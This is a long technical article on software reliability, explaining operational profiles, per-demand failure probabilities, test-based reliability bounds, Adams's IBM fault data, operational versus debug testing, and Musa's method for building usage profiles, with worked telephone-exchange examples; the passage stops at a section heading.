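# Operational profiles: why a software failure rate holds only for a stated pattern of use

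## What a software failure rate measures

An operational profile is a list of the things that users ask a program to do, together with the probability of each. Engineers need one to state how reliable a program is. The standard definition of software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, takes this definition from the American national standards body. For software, the environment is largely what people do with the program. Two customers can run identical copies and see very different failure rates because one of them makes heavier use of the parts that fail. A failure rate therefore describes a program under a particular pattern of use, and is incomplete if quoted without that pattern.

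The idea took shape at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where John Musa supervised the Software Quality Group. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, a paper from about 1979, Musa already tied reliability to a specified environment. He also considered listing every possible input to a program and counting the proportion that succeed, but thought this impractical because any useful program has far too many inputs. He added that the counts would also need weighting by how often each input occurs, which is more or less what an operational profile supplies. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to Musa, Iannino and Okumoto (1987), *Software reliability*, a textbook that grew out of a class inside Bell Laboratories. The purpose at that stage was to make tests resemble real use, so that reliability measured in testing would reflect it. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability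 engineering*, then gave a systematic procedure for building a profile and proposed also using it to divide development effort among a program's functions.

### Where the randomness comes from

A hardware part can wear out and fail in circumstances in which it worked the day before, but a program doesn't wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe software as pure design, meaning that every failure results from a mistake someone made in designing it. If a program fails on an input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the mistake (where "input" includes the program's stored state and the timing of events). People new to the field often ask, reasonably, why probability is used to describe software failures, since a program either contains no mistakes and never fails or contains some and fails on a fixed set of inputs.

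Nobody knows which inputs make a program fail, or which inputs it will receive. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, gives these as the two main sources of uncertainty about a program whose code does not change. Suppose a telephone program always drops the line when someone forwards a call to a number that is itself forwarding calls. The engineers have not noticed the defect and cannot say when a caller will next trigger it, so the dropped lines seem random to them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning ignorance of a settled fact, and the second aleatory, meaning chance in the world.

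Engineers often call software failures "systematic" to distinguish them from the random failures of hardware. Littlewood and Strigini find the word somewhat misleading. It correctly describes how a defect produces a failure, but the sequence of failures a user experiences depends on the order in which inputs happen to arrive, and is as uncertain as a sequence of hardware failures.

More testing reduces the first uncertainty but cannot realistically remove it. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, point out that all but the most trivial programs have orders of magnitude more distinct input combinations than anyone could test. An input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit out of thousands. A successful test is therefore much weaker evidence about similar inputs than loading a beam with ten tonnes is about whether it can hold nine.

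Littlewood wrote in 1996 that none of the older theory of hardware reliability was relevant to software, because software has no physical source of failure. In 2000 he and Strigini wrote that the language and mathematics of reliability theory suit software as well as they suit hardware. The first statement seems best read as being about the causes of failure and the second as being about the probability calculus, in which case they are compatible. A model of events arriving at a certain average rate may help with a program even though a model of metal fatigue does not.

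Repair adds further uncertainty. Littlewood notes that an attempted fix may fail or introduce a new defect, and that even when it succeeds, we don't know how much it has improved reliability. The rest of this section assumes that the program does not change.

### The basic terms

A failure is an occasion when a program does not deliver the required service. A fault is a defect in the program's code that can cause a failure when triggered. Failures happen when the program is in use, so one fault may cause a thousand failures or none.

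What counts as a failure depends on the customer, whom Musa left to say which departures from proper operation are unacceptable. The customer's requirement can cover speed as well as correctness, and Musa and Ackerman count a right answer that arrives after its deadline as a failure. Lyu cites a specific definition for telephone exchanges, under which an interruption becomes an outage after 3 seconds if it cuts off calls in progress, and after 30 seconds if it does not. Someone or something has to apply the definition to each result, and testers call that procedure the oracle. An oracle can mistakenly pass a bad output or reject a good one.

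A demand is one complete request put to the program, from start to reset. Engineers can divide the work of a program that never stops running, such as one in a telephone exchange, into separate demands, for example one per call. They group demands by operation, the kind of task the program performs, because no one could attach a probability to every individual input. The operational profile p gives each operation k its share p_k of the demands in actual use.

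The failure probability per demand, written θ(p), is the chance that the next demand drawn from the profile p ends in failure. The failure probability within a single operation k is θ_k. Failure intensity is the number of failures per unit of execution time under a stated profile.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, groups reliability in this sense with several other properties under dependability. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, so a program that often drops calls can be unreliable but still safe if the dropped calls do no harm. Security is protection against threats, including attackers who choose their inputs deliberately and, as Zhao notes, need not follow any profile of ordinary use.

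### One program, two customers

A hypothetical telephone program has three operations, each with its own probability of failure per demand: connecting ordinary calls (0.0001), forwarding calls (0.001), and setting up conference calls (0.01). Two firms run the same version of the program. Customer A's staff mostly make ordinary calls, while Customer B's staff forward calls all day and hold many conference calls.

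To find the failure probability that a customer experiences, multiply each operation's failure probability by its share of that customer's demands and add up the products:

θ(p) = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + p₃θ₃

| Operation | Failure probability | A's share | B's share | Contribution for A | Contribution for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 |
| Forwarded call | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.00009 | 0.00030 |
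| Conference call | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00010 | 0.00200 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00028 | 0.00235 |

Customer A sees 0.00028 failures per demand, or about one failure in 3,570 demands. Customer B runs identical code but sees 0.00235 failures per demand, or about one in 426, which is over eight times A's rate. If each customer makes 100 demands a day, A has a failure roughly every five weeks and B has one about every four days.

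The gap between the two customers looks wider when measured by reliability, the chance of getting through a stretch of use without a failure. If successive demands are independent draws from the profile, the chance of no failure in n demands is (1 − θ(p))ⁿ. For 1,000 demands, this is about 0.76 for customer A and about 0.10 for customer B. If B's conference failures came in clusters instead, perhaps because a failed conference left the program in a bad state for the next one, the chance of 1,000 demands without a failure could be higher even with the same average failure rate.

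The sum also assumes that a conference call is equally risky for both firms. If B's conferences have forty participants and A's have three, the single figure of 0.01 covers two different kinds of call and will be wrong for at least one firm. How finely to divide the operations is a practical decision, and the example assumes that someone has made it well.

Suppose a tester with no information about either customer gives each operation a third of the tests. The expected result is 0.0037 failures per demand, which is about 13 times the true figure for A and more than 1.5 times the true figure for B. It is the correct failure probability for a customer who divides demands equally among the three operations, but the program has no such customer.

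The two firms would also have different repair priorities. For A, the three operations contribute almost equally to the total failure rate, so eliminating every conference-call failure would cut it by about 36 percent, compared with 85 percent for B. A change in usage can affect the failure rate as much as a repair does, and can raise or lower it. If A's staff started making conference calls on B's scale, their failure rate would rise with no change to the code. Software does not wear out, but Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, lists an abrupt change in usage and incorrect modifications as ways it can become less reliable.

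For the same reason, a count of faults is a poor measure of reliability. E. N. Adams studied nine large IBM software products in 1984, and in Zhao's account about a third of the faults observed each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Zhao calculates, in a deliberately simple example, that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team that reported its progress in faults removed would make the first job look a hundred times larger than the second.

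### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Whether to count failures per demand or per unit of time depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini give an example of each. Flight-control software in an airliner runs continuously, and engineers usually translate the rule against catastrophic failures into a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong, and some of these systems are required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The two figures can't be compared without knowing how often demands on the protection system occur.

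Time has the practical advantage that hardware engineers already use it, so software failures per hour can be combined with the failure rates of processors and power supplies. Lyu gives the example of a military system required to average 100 hours between failures. Based on hardware alone, it would average 125.9 hours and meet the requirement. Including predicted software failure rates of 2.52 per hour in each of two subsystems reduced the average to 11.9 minutes.

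A failure rate also depends on how time is measured. Until 1975 software reliability models used calendar time, and researchers found that the best-fitting formula varied between projects. Musa proposed using execution time, the processor time a program consumes, arguing that software is under stress only when it runs. Musa and Ackerman treat failure intensity as a constant λ when the code and the profile are unchanged. The expected number of failures after τ hours of execution is then λτ, and the probability of no failures is e^(−λτ). In their example, a 0.995 chance of running 1,000 processor hours without failure corresponds to one failure in about 200,000 processor hours.

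If every demand on the telephone program takes one second of processor time, customer A's failure intensity is about 1.0 failure per processor hour and customer B's is about 8.5. If conferences take longer than ordinary calls, the program handles fewer of B's demands per processor hour, and the ratio between the two failure intensities changes. So converting a rate per demand to a rate per hour also requires the operational profile.

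Real programs can show much larger gaps than the one between A and B. Musa and Ackerman describe work by H. Dean Drake and Duane Wolting of Hewlett-Packard on the built-in software of two computer terminals. At the end of testing, the first terminal's software was failing 0.294 times per hour of testing. Customers used such terminals for about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so that rate is equivalent to 0.067 failures per calendar hour. The rate Drake and Wolting estimated from the terminal's first nine months on the market was 47,805 times lower than that.

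That factor combines several effects. The test engineers worked the terminals much harder than an ordinary user would and were trying to make them fail. The field estimate included a failure only when a terminal received a software revision, so it must have missed failures that customers put up with or never reported. Even so, when the two engineers divided the test results for the second terminal by the same factor, they predicted 1.41 failures per hundred terminals per year, and the observed figure was 1.58. Presumably the factor worked for both terminals because similar engineers had tested them in a similar way and similar customers had bought them.

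## How failure regions and usage weights combine

The sum that gave customers A and B different failure rates comes from what engineers call the input-domain model. The model treats a program as a fixed table in which every possible input either works or fails. Usage enters only through the probability that each input turns up. Write p(x) for the probability that the next demand is the input x, and let F(x) equal 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it works. Adding over all possible inputs gives

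θ(p) = Σ p(x) F(x)

Inputs that work contribute nothing, so θ(p) is the total probability of the inputs that fail.

Grouping the inputs by operation turns this into the formula from the telephone example. The failure probability within operation k, θ_k, is the sum of p(x) F(x) over that operation's inputs, divided by the operation's share p_k. Multiplying each θ_k by p_k and adding the results gives θ(p) = Σ p_k θ_k. Each θ_k still depends on usage probabilities, so customers A and B could have different values of θ_k for conference calls.

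The model dates from the 1970s. Eldred Nelson, at the American aerospace company TRW, proposed estimating a program's reliability by running it on inputs sampled from its expected use. In 1975, J. R. Brown and Myron Lipow, also at TRW, published a version in which testers divide the inputs into classes, estimate the failure probability in each class, and weight each estimate by the class's share of use.

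This approach suits programs that people run once to answer one question. Argonne National Laboratory's *Quantitative Software Reliability Analysis of Computer Codes Relevant to Nuclear Safety*, a 1981 study for the US nuclear regulator, covered such programs, including ones that calculate what would happen in a reactor accident. Most published models predicted failure rates over time for continuously running software, and the Argonne staff thought such rates had little significance for a single calculation. They also asked people who wrote and used the accident programs how likely a program was to fail, and concluded that a "generic" figure for a large safety program had little meaning because the answer depended on the application, the analyst's skill and how much experience others had with the program. In the model, an inexperienced analyst supplies a different p(x) from an experienced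 one.

### Estimating the probability from tests

If testers draw n demands from the profile p and see f failures, they estimate θ(p) as f/n. When the draws are independent, f follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimate is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Ten failures in 10,000 demands give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Brown and Lipow's version replaces f/n with Σ p_k f_k/n_k, where n_k and f_k are the numbers of tests and failures in class k. Testers can then test a rare operation more often than it occurs in ordinary use, because the weights p_k correct for the extra tests.

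Buyers of critical software usually want to see no failures at all, and a run without failures can still support an upper bound. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.001. The chance of n independent demands without a failure is then 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 1 percent at

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

If θ(p) is 0.001 or higher, the chance of seeing about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure is at most about 1 percent. A run that long therefore supports the claim that θ(p) is below 0.001 with 99 percent confidence. A team that applied this rule to many programs that missed the target would wrongly pass at most about one in a hundred of them. The probability that a particular program meets the target also depends on how good such programs usually are, so it can differ from 99 percent.

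A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many failure-free demands. The 10⁻⁴ required of some reactor protection systems needs about 46,000, which is laborious but possible with a simulator. The airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour would need 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. If testers plan from the start to allow one failure, they need about 6,600 demands to support a bound of 0.001, compared with about 4,600 if they allow none.

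A program's failure probability must be well below the target for the program to have a good chance of passing the test. The telephone program has a failure probability of 0.00028 under customer A's profile, less than a third of the 0.001 target, but it has only about a 28 percent chance of handling 4,603 of A's demands without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, its failure probability would have to be about 0.00002.

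Suppose the program passes on A's profile. Customer B runs the same code and sees 0.00235 failures per demand, more than twice the bound. The testers made no mistake, because their result applies only to the profile from which they drew the demands. Only about 46 of the 4,603 test demands would have been conference calls. At the same confidence, 46 conference calls without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of nearly one in ten for conference calls.

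When testers see no failures, f/n is zero, which is too optimistic an estimate. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing begins. The rule gives an estimate of 1/(t + 2) after t successful tests, or about 0.0002 after 4,603. For the control software of autonomous vehicles, they divide driving conditions into classes and add up p_i/(t_i + 2), where p_i is a class's share of driving and t_i is the number of successful tests in it. An untested class that makes up 1 percent of driving adds 0.005 to the total, which gives testers a reason to look at it. For a fixed number of tests, the sum is smallest when t_i + 2 is proportional to the square root of p_i, so a class that occurs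 a hundred times as often gets only about ten times as many tests.

However, the estimate depends heavily on how finely testers divide the inputs. Ten thousand successful tests in a single class give an estimate of 0.0001. Spreading the same tests evenly over 100 equally common classes gives 0.0098, almost a hundred times higher. The formula assumes no prior knowledge about each class and never uses a success in one as evidence about another. The estimate may therefore be far too pessimistic when two classes exercise nearly the same code.

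### What has to be true of the tests

All of these calculations assume that the draws are independent. If the telephone tests come in batches of ten near-identical calls that succeed or fail together, 4,600 demands provide only as much information as 460 independent ones, and the 99 percent bound is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Zhao likewise notes that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

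Each demand also has to start from a full reset. A telephone program that loses a little memory on every call might fail only after 50,000 calls without a restart, and testers who reset it before each call would never see the failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, suggest treating all the inputs between one reset and the next as a single input, which they admit is somewhat artificial. Testing also takes longer this way, since a day of continuous running may count as one demand.

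The version must stay fixed. Once a programmer repairs a fault, the earlier demands are evidence about the old version, so the count for the zero-failure bound starts again. Growth models, covered in a later section, try to use the results from before the repair as well. Finally, the oracle must be right. If it misses half of all failures, 4,603 apparently clean demands support a bound of 0.002, because the testers have bounded only the failures the oracle can recognise.

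### What one fault contributes

A fault usually causes failures on many inputs, and engineers call this set of inputs its failure region. The region's contribution to θ(p) is the probability that a demand falls inside it, however many inputs it contains. Suppose that one fault in the telephone program drops every call to an unassigned area code. Its region contains ten million ten-digit numbers, but its contribution is practically zero because almost nobody dials them. A second fault drops calls to only one number, the voicemail service, but its region contributes 0.02 because that number receives 2 percent of all calls.

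Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that some change to the program can correct without affecting other failing inputs or causing new failures. They distrust the word "fault" because programmers identify a fault by what they changed to fix it, and many different changes would have worked. One programmer might fix two groups of failing inputs separately, while another finds a single change that fixes both. The first would report two faults and the second would report one, although the program failed on the same inputs. In their calculations, Frankl and colleagues nevertheless assume that everyone who sees a given failure removes the same region, and under that assumption speaking of faults does little harm.

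Adams's 1984 study, the source of the 5,000-year faults mentioned earlier, is the best-known evidence on how much failure rates can differ between faults. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults they had not yet run into. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, say that he examined every failure report on the nine IBM products over several years and traced each one to its origin. The faults fall into eight classes according to how often one would cause a failure in a typical customer's use. If a thousand customers run the product, a fault that surfaces once in 5,000 years of use will affect one of them about every five years.

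The averages that Cobb and Mills give for the nine products are as follows.

| Average years of use between failures from one fault | Share of fixes | Share of failures for a typical user |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Dividing each class's share of fixes by its interval gives its relative failure rate, and scaling those rates to add up to 100 percent gives its share of failures, shown in the last column. The most frequent class has about one eightieth as many faults as the rarest but causes about 38 times as many failures. The two rarest classes account for 61.6 percent of the fixes and 2.9 percent of the failures, while the two most frequent account for 1.4 percent of the fixes and 53.7 percent of the failures.

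Even a complete count of the remaining faults would therefore be a poor guide to reliability. The 5,000-year class made up a similar share of the fixes in all nine products, between 31.2 and 34.3 percent, but the products all came from one company. The data also exclude faults that no customer had yet triggered, so the true proportion of very rare faults was presumably even higher.

A repair can also do more harm than the fault it removes. Suppose a fix for a fault that causes a failure every 5,000 years has a 1 percent chance of introducing a new fault that causes one every five years. The fix removes 0.0002 failures a year but adds 0.002 on average, so the customer is better off without it. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from relatively few high-rate faults found early in a product's life. He thought that once a product had some hundreds of months of use,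 a typical customer should deal with most newly found faults only after they caused trouble.

### Testing to find faults and testing to measure

Cobb and Mills used Adams's figures to calculate that tests drawn from expected use are about 21 times as effective as coverage tests at lengthening the average time between failures. Testers design coverage tests to exercise every path through the code. Both men advocated Cleanroom, a development method that relies on usage-based testing. More importantly, the calculation assumes that a coverage test is as likely to expose a rare fault as a frequent one. Adams's data came from customers, so they can't show which faults a tester's methods would have found.

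In operational testing, the tester draws demands from the operational profile to estimate reliability. In debug testing, the tester chooses demands that seem likely to fail, such as values at the edge of the permitted range, so that programmers can remove the faults. Either kind of testing can improve a program, but only operational testing produces failures at the rate customers will see. If debug testing improves programs much faster, a developer might reasonably give up the reliability estimate.

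In early simulations, Duran and Ntafos (1984) and Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class with choosing inputs at random, to see which method was more likely to produce at least one failure. Reviewing this work, Frankl and colleagues call random testing a surprisingly good competitor, though it was seldom better. It is possible to construct programs on which dividing the inputs works much better, because some class consists largely of failing inputs and even one test there will probably fail.

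Finding a failure is a poor measure of a test's success if the fault behind it rarely affects users. Frankl and colleagues, including Hamlet and Littlewood, therefore compared testing methods by the failure probability of the program that customers receive after testing and repair. Suppose an input in use falls in a fault's failure region with probability q, and each debug test hits that region with probability d. The fault survives T debug tests with probability (1 − d)ᵀ, so its expected contribution to the failure probability afterwards is q(1 − d)ᵀ. With operational tests, d equals q, and the expected contribution is q(1 − q)ᵀ. The program's expected failure probability is the sum of these terms over its failure regions.

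For a program with a single fault, debug testing delivers the better program when d, the chance that a debug test hits the fault, is greater than q, the chance that an operational test does. If debug tests cost more, a fixed budget buys fewer of them. When the probabilities are small, debug testing is then better only if d times the affordable number of debug tests exceeds q times the affordable number of operational tests. For example, debug testing has no advantage if each debug test is twice as likely to hit the fault but costs twice as much.

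When there are many faults, the result depends on which ones the debug tests find. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which debugging appears to succeed but does almost no good. For example, suppose a program has 100 faults, one with q = 0.005 and the other 99 with q = 0.000001 each, and every debug test has a 0.001 chance of hitting each fault. The program starts with a failure probability of about 0.0051. Five hundred debug tests remove about 39 faults on average and reduce the expected failure probability to 0.0031. Five hundred operational tests remove about one fault, usually the large one, and reduce it to 0.0005. Debug testing would look more successful by the number of faults removed, but it would leave the program about six times as likely to fail as operational testing would.

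Frankl and colleagues also constructed a case that favours debug testing. Their program has 20 faults, one with q = 0.001 and 19 with q = 0.0001. The debug testers divide the inputs into 20 classes with one fault in each and run the same number of tests in every class. Each test in the large fault's class has a 0.05 chance of revealing it, while each test in a small fault's class has a chance of only 0.00001. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing, because debug testing has removed the large fault and will hardly ever find the others.

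Debug testing delivers the more reliable program when testers' suspicions lead them to the faults that customers would meet most often, or when it is better than operational testing at finding nearly every fault. Operational testing does better when those suspicions lead mostly to faults that customers rarely trigger and the profile is accurate. Frankl and colleagues also show that, for a fixed total chance of hitting a fault on each test, it never helps to make a rarer fault easier to find than a more frequent one. With only one test, all of that chance should go to the most frequent fault, and as the number of tests grows, the best division among faults becomes more even. A team can't apply this rule directly because it doesn't know where its faults are.

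If a program is already so reliable that θ(p) is one in a million, 10,000 operational tests have only about a 1 percent chance of producing any failure, so debug testing is the only realistic way to improve the program further. But debug testing may still find nothing that matters, and it can't show that the program has reached a given reliability. These limits are a good reason to use both methods. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) examines how to combine them, with the explicit goal of improving reliability in use.

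These comparisons are calculations about invented programs, and nobody knows how often real faults resemble either example. Frankl and colleagues judged the case studies available in 1998 inconclusive, and noted that only a small minority of industrial organisations tested by simulating normal operation. Their main calculations also count every failure equally. A developer may be right to spend a month looking for a rare fault that could injure someone, even if the work hardly changes θ(p). The same formulas would still work if they counted only the dangerous failures.

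Debug testers choose inputs because they expect them to fail, so the proportion of their tests that fail does not estimate θ(p). Similarly, failures in past use predict future failures only if users neither choose nor avoid inputs because they fail. Ordinary users sometimes avoid them, which is harmless, as when callers learn that forwarding to a certain number drops the line and stop doing it. But an attacker who has found the inputs that trigger a 5,000-year fault can send one on every demand, so 4,600 failure-free demands from ordinary use put no limit on how often the attacker will succeed.

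## How Musa built a profile from customers down to operations

The calculations above assume that the operational profile is known, but someone has to produce it, often before the program exists. The necessary knowledge is spread across a company. Sales staff know who buys the product, systems engineers know what it must do, and programmers know which requests run the same code. In 1993 Musa set out a procedure for combining this knowledge. A team starts with the customers and divides their use of the product into smaller and smaller parts until each part is an operation that testers can run.

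The procedure has five levels: the customer profile, the user profile, the system-mode profile, the functional profile and the operational profile. Each level is a list of categories and their probabilities, which multiply from one level to the next. A team can skip a level that makes no difference. For example, a company with only one kind of customer does not need a customer profile.

### The five levels

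Suppose a company makes a telephone exchange and sells it to offices and hotels (all figures here are invented). Customers are the organisations that buy the product, and those that will use it in much the same way form one group. From sales records, the marketing staff estimate that offices generate 80 percent of the demands on the exchanges and hotels 20 percent. These must be shares of use, because customers may use the product at different rates. If hotels are a tenth of the customers but each makes a little over twice as many demands as an office, counting customers would put the hotels' share at 10 percent instead of 20.

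Users are the people who operate the product, and few of them took part in buying it. In offices, 95 percent of demands come from people using their phones, 4 percent from switchboard operators and 1 percent from administrators. In hotels, the shares are 70, 24 and 6 percent. Administrators therefore make 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.020 of all demands, operators 0.080, and people using their phones the remaining 0.900. Adding across customer groups is safe only if hotel administrators do much the same things as office administrators. If they don't, the team should treat them as two types of user.

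A system mode is a set of tasks that the team analyses together, usually because they occur under the same conditions. The exchange has an administration mode, which handles all of the administrators' demands, and two modes for calls, normal traffic and overload. Calls make up 0.98 of all demands, so if 5 percent of them arrive during overload, that mode has 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 of all demands and normal traffic has 0.931. The two are separated because calls compete for memory and processor time during overload, and the exchange may then fail in ways that it never would under normal traffic. Testers can run each mode with its own profile and then weight the results by each mode's share of demands.

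Functions are tasks as the users see them, and systems engineers can list them from the requirements before anyone has designed the program. In administration mode, 60 percent of demands are to change a phone's set-up, 15 percent to add a phone, 15 percent to remove one and 10 percent to update the directory. Administration mode accounts for 0.020 of all demands, so changing a phone's set-up accounts for 0.020 × 0.60 = 0.012 of them. The *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 1* (2013), from CSIAC, a US Department of Defense information centre, recommends that developers use the functional profile to decide which functions to build first.

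At this point the team also considers environmental variables, which are conditions that affect how the program carries out a task even when the user's request is the same. One is the type of phone. If a quarter of the phones are digital, and administrators change them as often as they change analogue ones, changes to digital phones are 0.003 of all demands.

The last step turns functions into operations, and it needs people who know the design. One function may become several operations, or several functions may run the same code and become one. In this exchange, moving a digital phone to another room runs different code from changing its services, and two thirds of the changes are to services. The share of the operation "change the services of a digital phone" is then

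0.020 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.002

or 20 demands in every 10,000.

| Level | Category | Usual source of the figures | Share of all demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and users | Administrators | Marketing staff, customers | 0.020 |
| System mode | Administration | Systems engineers, traffic records | 0.020 |
| Function | Change a phone's set-up | Systems engineers, users | 0.012 |
| Environmental variable | Digital phone | Installation records | 0.003 |
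| Operation | Change the services of a digital phone | Designers, testers | 0.002 |

### Explicit and implicit profiles

A team can write a profile explicitly or implicitly. An explicit profile lists every combination of the important variables' values and gives each combination a probability. An implicit profile lists each variable's values separately with their probabilities, and testers multiply these when they need the probability of a combination. For ten variables with three values each, an explicit profile needs 59,049 entries and an implicit profile needs 30. However, multiplying gives the right probability only if the variables are independent.

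CSIAC's explicit profile for a hypothetical telephone billing system has 12 operations, one for each combination of customer (residential or business), calling plan (none, national or international) and payment status (paid or delinquent). The most common, billing a residential customer who has no calling plan and has paid, makes up 91,646 of 154,286 occurrences, or 59.40 percent. Adding up the entries gives about 80 percent residential accounts, 75 percent with no calling plan and 99 percent paid. Multiplying those three figures also gives 59.4 percent.

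Seven numbers therefore reproduce nearly all of the 12 entries. The worst exception is the rarest operation, billing a delinquent business customer with an international plan. Multiplication gives it a share of 0.0001, while the explicit profile has 0.0003. A tester working from the implicit profile would run this operation a third as often as it occurs. The figures are invented, so they aren't evidence about real customers. But real dependence between variables could easily go unnoticed in a rare operation like this one, because an error of 0.0002 is too small to notice in the totals even though it is large for the operation.

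CSIAC also draws a profile as a tree, in which the probabilities at each branch depend on the branch before. If an operation takes its second path 20 percent of the time, then one branch of that path 80 percent of the time, then one branch of that 40 percent of the time, the whole route accounts for 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.064 of the operation's runs. A tree doesn't require the choices to be independent, but someone must estimate more probabilities. Usage models also describe the order in which people perform operations.

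### Starting from whoever initiates each operation

Musa's later books and courses used a simpler procedure, again with five steps. The team identifies who or what can initiate operations, lists the operations for each initiator, has experts review the list, finds how often each operation occurs, and divides each rate by the total to get a probability. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?*, a slide from Musa's teaching material, lists three kinds of initiator: users, external systems, and the system itself. The team finds the users by considering types of customer. It still uses customers and users to find operations, but no longer has to estimate a separate set of probabilities for each level.

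According to CSIAC, listing the initiators helps a team decide which experts to consult and often reveals operations it would otherwise miss. Musa's example for years was Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers phone in the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their voice and fax calls. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail. Nearly all the demands come from the telephone network, and the service itself initiates some of the rest, such as checking its own database. A team that thought only about subscribers would probably list entering the numbers and little else.

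Musa's *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999) gives a complete profile for the service. Williams's *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (2014), a tutorial based on Musa's course, gives a later version with different shares and an initial allocation of 500 test cases.

| Operation | Share in 1999 | Later share | Test cases for the later share |
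|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 0.21 | 105 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 0.19 | 95 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 | 0.13 | 65 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Enter forwarding numbers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 45 |
| Check a section of the number database | 0.009 | 0.009 | 5 |
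| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Musa changed the name and some details to keep the explanation simple and protect AT&T's data, so neither column is a measurement of a real service. In both versions the first seven operations account for 99 percent of use. In five of them the caller does the same thing, which is dial a number, but they are separate operations because the program acts differently depending on whether the subscriber has a pager and answers.

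Briand (2010), in the university lecture *INF4290 SRE*, describes an operation as a major task of short duration that returns control to the system when complete. Its processing must also differ substantially from that of other operations. Keeping operations short lets testers run many tests. Williams suggests, as a rough guide to substantial difference, that each operation should have more than 100 lines of code that another operation does not share. Sending a message or displaying a result is part of an operation and should not be listed as a separate one.

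A typical profile has between 20 and several hundred operations. Each operation usually needs at least one test case, so the test budget limits how many operations are practical. When the list is too long, CSIAC recommends combining operations that share the same input variables.

According to Musa's material, building a profile takes about half a staff hour per operation, or one to two weeks for a small product. These figures agree for a product with roughly 80 to 160 operations. CSIAC repeats the estimate of one to two weeks but warns that little data exists. Later releases take less work because the team usually only has to review and adjust the old profile. A higher figure sometimes quoted, between 0.1 and 3 percent of a project's total cost, comes from Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* and covers software reliability engineering as a whole. Musa was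 making a living teaching the method by then, so independent figures would be useful.

### Where the shares come from

The best way to estimate how often each operation occurs is usually to count what people did with the previous release or a similar product. Testers can find these counts in system logs, or programmers can add code that records each operation. CSIAC warns about filler operations, which some systems run when idle. If a telephone exchange fills idle time with database checks, its log might consist mostly of those checks, and a profile taken straight from the log would leave few tests for calls.

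A new feature has no usage log, but Musa argues in the StickyMinds article that the business side of the company already has figures that software developers often overlook. A company rarely approves a new product without a business case, which must estimate how much customers will use the product's functions to show that the product will make a profit. These estimates are better than nothing, but the people who made them wanted the product approved, so they had a reason to be optimistic about the new features.

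If no such figures exist, the team has to estimate them with help from experienced engineers and users. CSIAC and Williams suggest the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Williams also suggests grouping rare operations and giving each the same probability, which avoids arguments about differences that nobody can estimate.

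Adding a feature also changes the other shares. Suppose the old exchange handles 9,500 operations an hour and the marketing staff expect 500 video calls an hour in the new release. If the video calls are all additional, they will have a share of 0.05 and every old share will fall by 5 percent. If 300 of them replace conference calls, the total is only 9,700 an hour. Video calls then have a share of about 0.052, and conference calls may have lost most of theirs. So the team also has to predict which existing operations the new feature will replace. Musa thought a profile with errors was still far better than none.

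### Choosing the tests

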